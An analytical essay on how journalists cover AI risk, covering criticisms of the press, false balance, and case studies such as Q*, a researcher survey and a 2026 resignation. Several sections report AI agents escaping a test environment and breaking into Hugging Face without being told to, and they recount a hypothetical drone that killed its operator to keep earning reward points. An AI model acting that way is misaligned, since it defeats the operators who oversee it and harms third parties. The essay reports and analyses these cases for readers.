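Critics who make the third charge accept that many of the warnings are sincere but object to their effects. They argue that attention is limited, so discussing a hypothetical catastrophe leaves less time for harms that are already happening. In their view, the companies benefit because people arguing about superintelligence are not asking about stolen data or badly paid workers, and because the warnings make the product seem immensely powerful.

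Gebru, Bender and two colleagues, who had co-written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, were dismayed by the positive press for the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month halt. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they objected that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing, including the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker and her co-authors later blamed journalists directly for inviting predictions of disaster, according to University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*.

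The argument returned in September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX joined calls for AI development to slow down. Lennard refused to guess whether they meant it, but wrote that either way, talk of existential risk was a convenient way to avoid known harms, and that it came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Richard Seymour went further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) and read the warnings as a demand for investment. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), Ball thought many of those giving the warnings were sincere, but feared the warnings could still obscure fraud, child abuse images and deepfakes.

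The fullest reply is a philosophical paper, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), which restates the charge as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects, and the second is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. The paper responds to each claimed effect in turn.

| Claimed effect of extinction talk | Reply from Swoboda and colleagues |
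|---|---|
| It increases hype and investment | Investment did surge, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry more simply |
| Technology executives dominate debates on policy and argue for self-regulation | Executives dominate such debates in many industries, and tobacco and energy companies did so by playing risks down |
| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI used contracts to stop staff from warning regulators, which suggests a wish to avoid the subject |
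| Politicians write laws about future AI | In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

They also rejected the second premise. They argued that attention to one risk can increase attention to others, and cited evidence that public interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady while worry about extinction rose. They conceded that some distraction was possible, because a government worried mainly about extinction might, for instance, put less effort into removing bias from training data. By Weiss-Blatt's standard, readers should also know that one of the seven philosophers and researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter.

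The reply about company silence is weaker now, since executives spoke publicly about the risks in September 2026. But their warnings did little to support the sales-pitch theory either. Lennard acknowledged that AI shares had fallen in the days around the warnings, which is not what one would expect from a sales pitch. A few days of share prices can't settle the matter, though, and a company that lost money in September could still gain if politicians later let it write the rules.

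The reply that attention can grow applies better to public opinion and lawmaking than to a news bulletin, because a half-hour programme that leads with extinction has less time for everything else. The charge that extinction coverage crowds out present harms still assumes that editors would otherwise have used the time for biased software or data centres. They might have used it for a politician's WhatsApp messages, as several British papers did on the morning after the 2023 statement. Researchers have used a survey experiment to test a separate question, whether people who read about extinction lose interest in present harms.

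Ball's complaint about responsibility is more persuasive. He objected that reporters described the model in the Hugging Face incident as having "gone rogue", which made the incident sound like something that just happened to OpenAI. He cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that the safeguards against hacking were off and that engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. She concluded that OpenAI lacked proper security. An article that left this out would have understated the company's responsibility. But Mitchell's explanation covers only how the agents were able to get out, and readers should also learn why they tried, since nobody had asked them to. A thorough reporter would ask the company about both.

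### Reporters dismiss AGI as marketing

The fourth charge comes from people who think AI may soon become far more powerful. Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI publication Transformer, made it in *The media reckons with AGI*, part of a December 2024 set of predictions for the year ahead. He wrote that the people who build AI are really trying to create AGI, and that many of them expected to do so within two years. Independent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Hinton also thought it could come soon. If they were right, Hashim argued, AGI would transform work, war and politics, and the public should have a say. Yet he thought almost everyone seriously considering the possibility worked at an AI company, because most journalists met the subject with "an eyeroll and a scoff".

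He wanted newsrooms to stop dismissing AGI as a marketing stunt and to put much more money and staff into covering AI. He also wanted them to examine what a world with AGI should look like, how police and armies would use it, and whether governments were doing enough about catastrophic risks.

Insiders' sincerity is weak evidence that they are right. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport believes that a real commitment to futurist ideas drives much of the companies' irresponsible behaviour, but he thinks the ideas are wrong and expects "cyber mayhem" more than catastrophe. A reporter could accept everything Hashim wrote about what insiders believe and still reasonably conclude that they are mistaken.

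Charlie Warzel, a technology journalist, argued instead in the Straight Arrow article that a healthy press should focus on what AI can do now and leave hypotheticals about the future alone. That would protect readers from much nonsense, but hypotheticals can soon become real. An AI agent breaking out of a test and hacking another company was hypothetical when Hashim wrote, and it happened within two years. Newspapers also cover hypotheticals every day when they write about the next election or future interest rates.

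Hashim conceded that the insiders could be wrong, so his argument depends only on a reasonable chance that they are right. Its weakest part is the claim about "most journalists", for which he gave no count. He also had a professional interest in the remedy, because he was then grants director at Tarbell, which funds reporting on AI. The coverage also changed within months, when several newspaper columnists began to write about AGI as something that might arrive soon.

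### What early climate coverage can teach

Hashim supported his charge mainly by comparing coverage of AGI with coverage of climate change. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that man-made climate change was real, imminent and potentially catastrophic. According to Hashim, journalists failed to take the warning seriously and for decades presented both sides of a question that scientists had largely settled. He feared that they were repeating the mistake with AGI.

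This mistake is called false balance, which means giving two positions roughly equal weight when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one. The classic study, *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), compared a random sample of 636 news articles about global warming with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The articles were published between 1988 and 2002 in four leading American newspapers.

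Of the 340 articles on whether people were causing the warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to the idea that natural changes explained everything. Another 35% mentioned both views but stressed the human contribution, the approach closest to the science. About 6% presented only the case for human causes, and another 6% stressed the doubts. Most of the newspapers' coverage therefore made a lopsided debate among scientists look even, although each article may have seemed fair.

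The study contradicts Hashim's chronology, though. In 1988 and 1989 the great majority of the coverage stressed human causes and matched the science of the time. Boykoff and Boykoff tested the gap between the newspapers and the scientists for each year, using a score where about 2 or more means the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The score was 1.6 in 1988 and 1.5 in 1989, then jumped to 4.8 in 1990. With only about 23 relevant articles a year on average, the early scores can't prove that the coverage was sound. But the articles give little sign that the press had ignored Hansen.

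The change in 1990 was mostly political. A small group of sceptics had become organised and well known, and government officials, often using the sceptics' findings, overtook scientists as the most quoted sources. The coverage became "balanced" the same year the IPCC published its first report. If AI follows the climate pattern, coverage will be worst after the subject becomes a party-political fight, and journalists who think they are being fair will be most at risk of misleading readers.

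Hashim also wrote that the failure had "undoubtedly" made the public and politicians take climate change less seriously. Boykoff and Boykoff studied articles and did not measure what readers believed. Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), a blog post critical of their study, cited surveys in which Americans strongly accepted that greenhouse gases were altering the climate. Those surveys make "undoubtedly" too strong, but they don't rule out the effect, because people can accept the science and still give climate change a low priority.

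Inkstain's later post, *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), separated the science of climate change from the question of what to do about it, a distinction that matters more for AI. The Boykoffs had also examined 367 articles about what to do, and counted 78% of them as balanced between urgent, compulsory action and a cautious, voluntary approach. They treated this as bias too, because scientific bodies had called for immediate action. *Boykoff Revisited* accepted that there was a real problem with coverage of the science, but objected to judging coverage of policy the same way. Scientists can establish that emissions warm the planet, but whether a country should tax petrol also depends on what its people value, so a reporter is right to include several views.

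### Balance when the experts disagree

Experts do not agree on the chance that AI will cause extinction, so balanced coverage does not distort a consensus. Hinton and Yann LeCun are both eminent, and Swoboda and colleagues observed that their assessments differ so wildly that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. No body has published an assessment of this risk with the standing of an IPCC report. The BBC therefore represented expert opinion correctly when it included LeCun's objection in 2023, and cutting the objection to avoid false balance would have misled readers.

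Some narrower questions do have answers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an article that gave equal space to someone who denied this would be falsely balanced. But the incident's implications for more capable systems are open to dispute. A reporter therefore has to decide for each question whether to give opposing views equal space, which is harder than finding one believer and one sceptic for the whole subject.

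Reporters also need to treat experts who disagree about a probability differently from experts who disagree about a fact. Suppose one scientist puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and another at 1%. Either estimate would alarm any government if the danger were an asteroid, but quoting the scientists as two sides makes them look like a believer and a denier. A reporter could more usefully ask why their estimates differ, and may find that they expect different things from the next few years of research.

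A journalist without the time or knowledge to test a claim finds someone who opposes it and leaves readers to choose. Boykoff and Boykoff quoted earlier researchers who called balance "a surrogate for validity checks". In coverage of climate change, this habit created false balance by giving the weaker side too much credit. It can also do damage where the disagreement is real, as it is with AI, because it leaves readers with two confident assertions and no way to weigh them.

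At a conference described in the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026), Bloomberg climate reporter Akshat Rathi drew another lesson from his beat, which was to be wary of taking companies at their word. Technology companies had promised to reach net-zero emissions by 2030 and to power their data centres with renewable energy, but they have since stepped back from those promises and turned to AI. The same history therefore supports the first charge as well as the fourth.

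### Repeating a claim and mocking it

Coverage can be shallow whether it accepts a claim or dismisses it. Suppose the head of an AI company says that AGI will arrive within three years. One article repeats the forecast under a large headline, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's criticism. Another calls it a pitch to investors, which fits Hashim's. One newspaper could publish both on the same day. Neither article explains what the company's systems can do now, why its head expects the remaining problems to be solved within three years, or what would show that the forecast was wrong.

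The charges of optimism and panic can both be true for a similar reason. Katharina Schell, deputy editor-in-chief of the Austrian news agency APA, told the Reuters Institute's 2025 conference that coverage in her region was "either euphoric or scared". Weiss-Blatt and Hashim can also both be right about the same newspaper, if it prints a frightening headline about extinction twice a year and ignores the subject the rest of the time.

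Ball thinks the extinction scenarios are fantasies, but he shares Hashim's complaint that nobody examines them. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he described an interview on the BBC's *Newsnight* in which Hinton said that a chance of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable". The presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god." Ball believes a follow-up question would have exposed how little basis the number had, but Hashim would presumably expect Hinton to have an answer. The presenter could have served both critics and her viewers by asking how anyone arrives at 10%.

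The critics do disagree about how much coverage each risk should get. Kapoor and Narayanan ended the post about their checklist by warning that stories of AI wiping out humanity overshadow the problems of bias and of tools that nobody has shown to work. Hashim wanted much more reporting on AGI. An editor with a single AI reporter can't satisfy both, and her choice will depend on how likely and how near she thinks AGI is.

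Some of the disagreement comes from the word "AI". In March 2026, Joanna Kao, a senior editor at the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, complained that reporters use it as a catch-all without explaining which technology they mean. According to *The AI stories we tell* (2026), she thought this made it hard for people to judge whether the right kind of AI was being used for a problem, and who benefited. The vagueness helps powerful technology companies because it discourages questions.

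The critics' own examples support Kao's point. Kapoor and Narayanan's checklist was mostly about narrow products that graded homework or watched students during exams, while Hashim was writing about AGI. Bakpax's failure is not evidence about whether AGI is near, and a chatbot's skill at mathematics is no reason to trust a program that predicts crime. When an article calls all of these "AI", a reader may carry confidence or fear from one to another without noticing.

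Kao also suggested that reporters revisit old announcements to check whether the promises came true, which she thought they seldom do. This takes less work than an investigation, and it would hold Hashim's insiders to the same standard as the makers of Bakpax.

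## How do misleading stories about AI risk come about?

A statement about AI risk usually passes through several people before it becomes a headline. A researcher gives a talk or writes a post, a reporter summarises it, other outlets rewrite the summary, and an editor cuts the result to ten words. Any of these people, including the researcher, can lose the meaning. In four of the best-known cases, the meaning was lost at different steps, and critics of the press have sometimes blamed the wrong person.

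### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He described training a drone in simulation to destroy anti-aircraft missiles. The drone earned points for each target it destroyed, but a human operator sometimes refused permission to fire. In Hamilton's account, the drone killed the operator because the refusals kept it from earning points. When the trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

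The society published a summary of the talk on its website, and in early June news outlets reported that a military AI had killed its operator in a simulated test. The Air Force replied that it had run no such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military.

Fast Company Middle East's *POV*, a journalist's column from that week, blamed a "shady blog post" and the mainstream outlets that picked it up. That is unfair to the society, whose post repeated what Hamilton had told the audience. The error began with Hamilton, who presented a hypothetical as something that had happened. The outlets were at fault for publishing an extraordinary claim before asking the Air Force, which denied it as soon as somebody asked. The columnist thought many of the reporters were excellent but tired, and under pressure to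 publish fast.

The correction came quickly, within about a day, but someone who read only that the story was false would have missed the real problem Hamilton's scenario illustrates. A system rewarded for a score may find a way to raise it that its designers never intended. Hamilton said the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible, and Bart Selman had raised the same worry in 2015.

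### Q* and the "threat to humanity"

In November 2023, a few days after OpenAI's board had fired and then rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported that several employees had written to the board about Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), an AI system that could solve grade-school maths problems. According to the report, they had warned that the discovery could "threaten humanity".

Reuters relied on other people's descriptions of the letter and told its readers that it had not seen the letter itself. The Verge soon quoted a source who said the board had never received such a letter.

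In an essay that Nieman Lab republished in 2024, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist with a master's degree in computer science, found the story puzzling because computers have been better than people at arithmetic for decades. Q* reportedly solved word problems, which are harder for software, but he didn't think this would obviously lead to human-level intelligence. Reuters explained the connection in a couple of sentences, saying that a maths problem has only one right answer, so a system that can solve it must be better at reasoning.

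Reuters left out research that OpenAI had published that May on solving maths problems by breaking them into small steps. With that context, readers could have seen Q* as the probable next stage of work that was already public. In a December article, Lee used this and other research to infer that OpenAI was likely building a way for AI to search through many possible solutions to a problem.

Of the five complaints about coverage, shallowness best fits Reuters' story. Its reporters may have accurately described what their sources told them, but they lost the meaning when they had to explain why a maths program might be dangerous. The story contained no obvious false statement to correct. The missing context appeared weeks later, in a newsletter for people already interested in AI.

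Reuters' sources turned out to be right that the maths mattered. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. Reuters had already reported that the project behind it had been called Q*. Other companies soon built "reasoning" models of their own. But the original story gave readers no way to judge how a system that did school-level maths could endanger anybody.

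Lee blamed incentives more than individual reporters. A reporter working on a story about a breakthrough has a reason not to ask too many sceptical questions, because the work will be wasted if the technology turns out to be unimportant. Stories about wrongdoing create the opposite incentive, to give a company no benefit of the doubt. Lee's example was a *Washington Post* report that fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot had "surged". The report didn't say how many miles people had driven with Autopilot on, so readers couldn't tell whether the system was making cars safer or more dangerous.

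### "Half of AI researchers"

The most famous statistic about AI extinction also often appeared without the number of researchers it was based on. In 2023, many people repeated that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. The figure came from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a small California research group that studies the future of AI.

AI Impacts contacted about 4,270 people who had published papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. It asked a random part of that group for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Only 162 people answered that question. Their median answer was 10%, so half of them, about 81 people, gave 10% or more.

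In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two campaigners on the effects of technology, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, wrote about the survey in *The New York Times*. They said that over 700 academics and researchers from leading AI companies had taken part, and that half of them had put the chance of human extinction (or permanent disempowerment) at 10% or more. That was the number of people in the whole survey, not the number who answered this question. In a talk the same spring, Harris and Raskin attributed the claim to "AI researchers" and mentioned only extinction. That version leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their fate.

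The survey result therefore lost its meaning mostly when campaigners turned it into a slogan, before the news reports. Reporters who repeated the slogan could have found the original result on AI Impacts' website. Critics, including Melanie Mitchell, questioned the slogan within weeks, but it continued to circulate.

The small number of answers is the lesser problem. A random sample of 162 people has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so "half" might really have been anything from 42% to 58%. The low response rate creates a larger uncertainty, which that margin leaves out. Suppose that only a quarter of the researchers who ignored the survey would have answered 10% or more. The share among everyone contacted would then be:

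(0.17 × 50%) + (0.83 × 25%) ≈ 29%

Nobody knows whether the people who didn't reply were more or less worried than those who did. A reporter who writes "half of AI researchers" assumes that both groups were equally worried.

The answers also depended on the wording. AI Impacts asked another random group about the chance that AI advances of any kind would cause the same outcomes, and their median was 5%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. The two groups contained different people, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the results show that the answers are rough guesses.

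A larger survey gave the claim some support. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in January 2024 by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts and elsewhere, reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The slogan's figure was at the top of that range. The response rate was again low, at about 15%, so an accurate report would say "between 38% and 51% of the researchers who replied".

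### September 2026: who gave the 10% estimate?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report carried by Fortune. AP asked Coxon, Anthropic and OpenAI for comment but had received no answers by publication, so its reporter had little more than the posts to work with.

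Coxon had also explained how the danger arises. In The Next Web's summary, researchers see the hazards clearly but continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. Coxon thought private companies should not make such a decision alone. A sceptic can assess this argument about competition without knowing how likely extinction is, but it was much harder to fit into a headline than "kill us all".

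The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He wrote that he and his colleagues really believed AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

So the estimate was Hubinger's. Several outlets reported it correctly, including CBS News in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, but others changed it. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* on the San Francisco site SFist, credited Hubinger but dropped "more than" from the headline. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* on the small site Auton AI News, combined Hubinger's number with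 Coxon's deadline. ABC's evening news anchor, David Muir, gave the correct number but attributed it to the wrong kind of source.

| Version | Who said it | How likely | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | the head of alignment science at Anthropic | more than 10% | within the next decade |
| CBS News' headline | an Anthropic researcher | more than 10% | no date |
| Maxwell's headline | an Anthropic researcher | 10% | within 10 years |
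| Chen's headline | Jacob Coxon | 10% | by 2030 |
| Muir on ABC | "a former AI researcher" | more than 10% | in a decade |

Chen's headline is the worst of these because it changes both who made the forecast and the period it covers. "The end of the decade" is 2030, while "the next decade" runs to 2036. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4% would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger did not say how he would spread it, so readers cannot work out his estimate for 2030 from his post. The points under Chen's headline credit the estimate to Hubinger, so whoever wrote the headline could have corrected it by checking the article.

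Muir's mistake looks smaller, but it affects how viewers judge the source. A former researcher may have a grievance or may not know what the company is doing now. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic and was responsible for work on the problem he described. Muir may have confused him with Coxon, who had resigned. There appears to have been no correction, although The Next Web had quoted both men's posts by the morning of 9 September.

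Coxon's career also caused confusion. AP reported that he had spent a combined three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, but Fortune ran the same report under a headline about what he saw in "3 years of working at the lab". Bode wrote that he had been at Anthropic for "all of four months". That may be correct, but it leaves out his time at OpenAI, where he would have spent most of the three years, even though his complaint was about both companies.

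AP also made one sentence milder than the original. It reported that some people working on AI believed it could "threaten human life" by the end of the decade, whereas Coxon had written that it could kill us all. AP's phrase also covers much smaller dangers, such as a defective car. Cautious wording can lose a source's meaning as easily as alarming wording can, though critics rarely complain about it.

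### The calls for a slowdown and the "hoax" reply

A resignation and a colleague's post might have faded from the news in a few days, but on Saturday 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development. A chronology in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a long blog post, lists his rivals' responses. Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's first commitment. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said more cautiously that "the direction is correct".

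One reason Amodei gave was the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI said its models had carried out on their own. According to the AP report *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (ABC News, 2026), he feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Altman wrote that competitive pressure did not justify recklessness, and asked the government to help with international coordination.

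On Monday 14 September, Savannah Guthrie opened NBC's *Today* with "Doomsday warning!" She told viewers that leading AI developers were calling for a slowdown and "saying humanity itself is at risk". Tim Graham (2026) quoted her opening and Muir's on ABC in *BROADCAST BIAS*, a Fox News column that the Maryland radio station WFMD reposted.

Guthrie had a basis for both halves of her sentence. The executives had asked for a slowdown, and Altman and Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. But the reasons AP quoted from that weekend were about the internet, competition and enormous financial damage. Those are easier to understand and check than the end of humanity, and they would have justified a lead story too. When Guthrie asked how worried people should be, her guest, Josh Tyrangiel of *The Atlantic*, answered "Extremely worried", but he at least described a real event, the Hugging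 Face incident.

By then several timescales were circulating, and they referred to different things. Amodei's six to twelve months was for a swarm that could take over the internet. Hubinger's estimate covered extinction over ten years, and Coxon had written about the end of the decade. SmarterArticles adds that Coxon gave the BBC a worst case of two years, and six months to a year for one scenario involving swarms of agents. Someone half-listening to the news that weekend could easily have concluded that experts expected humanity to die within a year.

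President Donald Trump answered on Monday in a series of social media posts. He called the idea that AI would take over the world or destroy humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also called the campaign against AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. He got some support from Jensen Huang, who has called the risks overblown and who heads Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on.

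Muir led that evening's programme with the president's rejection of the warnings, then contrasted the estimate of more than 10% with the "high-IQ president" remark. (Graham dates the broadcast to the 15th, but Bonilla had posted his criticism of Muir's introduction by 1:11 that morning.) Muir reported Trump's remark accurately, but the contrast presented a question about AI as a contest between the president and the researchers, and viewers learned little about why either side might be right. Trump also compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he also called a hoax. Coverage of climate change became misleadingly balanced after the subject became political, and in September 2026 AI risk seemed to be moving the same way.

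### What the critics objected to

Some of the objections that followed were about facts, which a reader can check. Others were about how to interpret the facts or which ones deserved attention. Critics often mixed the two kinds in a single paragraph, which made their weaker points sound as solid as their stronger ones.

Bode attacked the coverage from the left. His best factual point, which Forlini also made, was that Coxon had offered no evidence. He was less accurate about Coxon's claims, writing that Coxon's main concern was that software had "gone sentient" and was thinking about killing every human being. The posts quoted in the news warned of systems that would "soon" be superhuman at hacking and able to acquire power and resources. That prediction about AI's abilities could come true whether or not the software was conscious.

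The rest of Bode's case was interpretation. Like earlier critics, he thought the doomsday talk served the companies' interests, and he expected it to lead to laws that protect them from competitors. He also complained that journalists never asked Coxon how he had voted. On Fox News, Coxon had praised Trump's ability to make a deal with China and agreed that global warming doomsday scenarios were overplayed. Bode took this as a sign that Coxon might be an unreliable narrator. The remarks are a reason to question Coxon's judgment outside his own field, but they are weak evidence about whether Anthropic and OpenAI are taking too many risks.

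On the right, Graham objected to "forecasts, not facts". He thought the networks wanted to frighten viewers about the future instead of reporting the day's events, and his column compared the coverage with earlier panic about global warming. A rule against forecasts would exclude much ordinary journalism, including reports on interest rates and hurricanes. His objection also doesn't fit his example, because the executives' appeal and the president's reply were both new events.

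Bonilla went further and saw a media campaign for "regulatory capture", in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. He and Bode agree about very little, but both suspected that the alarm would lead to laws that suit the big AI companies. Trump argued the opposite, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. A reporter could test these theories by asking who would gain from a particular bill, but none of the theories shows whether the danger is real.

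In France, Prévost called the coverage a journalistic failure in *L'IA va tous nous tuer* ("AI is going to kill us all"), written for the media criticism site Arrêt sur images. He described a week of panic that delighted the AI industry. This is again mostly interpretation, but he had a factual reason to put quotation marks around "whistleblower". A whistleblower normally discloses information about wrongdoing. Coxon made a serious accusation in public, but his posts disclosed beliefs more than hidden facts.

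Linehan complained in the *Irish Times* that the coverage left readers short on answers. That is a complaint about depth, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Part of the remedy is evidence from inside the companies. Some arrived on 29 September, when *The New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the July attack. According to emails the newspaper had seen, they feared that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Workers said executives had replied that testing must go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduced the opening of the report. Unlike Coxon's posts, these emails about a particular decision gave readers something they could judge.

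### Can an AI system "go rogue"?

Critics of all kinds disliked the phrase "went rogue". Some headlines about the 2023 drone used it, and in 2026 reporters also called OpenAI's models rogue. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, a report for *TIME*, wrote of "a rogue AI escaping its testing environment". The *Times* article about the ignored warnings began by describing OpenAI's technology as having gone "rogue".

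Part of this language came from OpenAI itself. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* collected headlines that followed the company's July announcement, including one in which the television station ABC7 reported that OpenAI said its technology had "acted on its own". Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow that the announcement was publicity first and an apology second. He added that if he had committed criminal hacking, lawyers would have written his press release. Saying that a product acted alone may be accurate, but it also makes the product sound powerful.

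Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, an advice column by Anika Collier Navaroli, made the fullest case against the phrase in October 2026. She compared OpenAI's agents to a young relative who had connected an iPad to a hotel's Wi-Fi without being given the password, knowing from an earlier holiday that it required only a surname and a room number. She argued that nobody would say the child had "escaped containment". Like Ball, she thought such language hid the responsibility of the people who built the system. She cited AP, which had told journalists in September that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". AP advised them to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect.

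That advice would improve most articles. The comparison with the child is less convincing, because it shows that getting past a weak lock doesn't take extraordinary intelligence, which is a reason to worry about a system that tries thousands of locks. A parent would also need to know that a child had used the Wi-Fi against orders, whatever the parent called it.

Marcus objected on different grounds, calling the agents "so-called rogue" because they "actually do what they are programmed to do". A computer does follow its code, but engineers don't write out a modern AI model's behaviour line by line. They train the model, and it can act in ways they neither wanted nor expected. Perrigo reported that OpenAI's employees had not directed the attack and did not know about it for several days. An article that said only that the models did what they were programmed to do could leave readers thinking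 that somebody at OpenAI had ordered the break-in.

Both sides accept that the models broke in, but they disagree about how to interpret it. "Rogue" can mean that a machine has turned against its makers, for which there is no good evidence here. It can also mean that a system did something outside its instructions, which is roughly what happened. The best reason to avoid the word is that readers can't tell which meaning a reporter intends. "OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test, without being told to" is longer, but it names the company and doesn't imply a motive.

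But the phrase doesn't always protect the company. The *Times* used it in a report that blamed OpenAI's executives for ignoring warnings, and Marcus called for OpenAI's management to be replaced after reading the report. Whether reporters investigate who made the decisions matters more than whether they use the word "rogue".

### Did the story deserve to lead the news?

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called the July attack the first publicly known case of autonomous AI agents designing and carrying out such an operation, and argued that few people seemed ready to accept its implications. (Its author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) Perrigo described the attack as the kind of "warning shot" that safety advocates had long expected. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced within about a week of each other that their models had gained unauthorised access to real computer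 systems.

Hubinger's post was unusual because he was responsible for the work and said publicly that his company had no plan for the problem. The Next Web observed that the post was neither a leak nor the complaint of a disgruntled former employee. His statement was newsworthy even for readers who think extinction very unlikely, because it concerned the state of safety work at a company building more powerful systems. The BBC, *The Guardian* and Axios all covered his estimate, according to SmarterArticles.

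By 14 September there was also a political story. Rival executives had asked for a slower pace, and the president had called the danger a hoax. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence, and the UN's human rights chief had asked governments for "cast-iron guarantees" on safety. Editors would normally lead with a dispute that large about any major industry, and polls taken that week showed the public was paying attention.

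The objections to how the networks told the story are more persuasive than the objections to where they placed it. The estimate of more than 10% was the weakest reason to lead with the story, because it was one man's judgment and he did not explain in the post how he reached it. The July attack and the executives' appeal were stronger reasons, because reporters could investigate the attack and ask the executives what they would do about their appeal. Muir could have kept the estimate and been accurate by calling it the personal view of a current Anthropic researcher, which would have added perhaps two seconds to the broadcast.

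## How does a journalist or commentator come to understand AI risk?

Anyone could have corrected David Muir's description of Evan Hubinger by rereading the post. Reuters' thin explanation of Q* was harder to fix, because a reporter needs to know something about AI research to explain what school-level maths has to do with danger.

Few researchers have studied how reporters come to understand AI risk, and none seems to have followed journalists through their first years on the AI beat and measured what they understood. Apart from some interviews, most of the evidence comes from well-known writers who have described how they learned the subject or explained publicly why they changed their minds. These accounts are good evidence of what the writers found persuasive, but can't establish that the writers understood it or that their stated reasons are what changed their minds.

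### Where most reporters start

In 2023 Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, published AI primers for journalists. Its staff had first interviewed reporters who had never written about AI, on beats from health care to property. Several said they would turn down an AI story because it would be too intimidating. Siegel Family Endowment's *Raising the Bar on AI Reporting*, in which two of the staff describe the project, does not give the number of people interviewed. The staff also held two group events, which brought 13 AI experts together with journalists from 28 publications.

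The interviewees turned first to other journalists to learn about an unfamiliar subject. A colleague who knows the beat may well be the best teacher available, but relying on colleagues also spreads one reporter's mistakes and favourite experts to others. Eleanor Tursman, who researched the primers, complained that outlets end up with "the same five men being interviewed".

*Motivations, Goals, and Pathways for AI Literacy for Journalism* (Cai and Nishal, 2023) proposes a curriculum for reporters. It draws on two earlier studies but doesn't give the sample size of either. In a case study by Bronwyn Jones, Rhianne Jones and Ewa Luger, journalists often confused AI, algorithms and automation, and guessed at what they didn't understand. Josh Anderson and Anthony Dudo interviewed science journalists and found that a scientific background helped them question dense material, but that reporters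 could see technical training as far too time-consuming.

Confusing AI with automation matters a good deal for stories about risk. Tursman's example of simple automation was a teaching program that moves pupils up a level if they score above 80%. A reporter thinking only of that kind of program will find it absurd that an AI system could do something nobody at the company intended.

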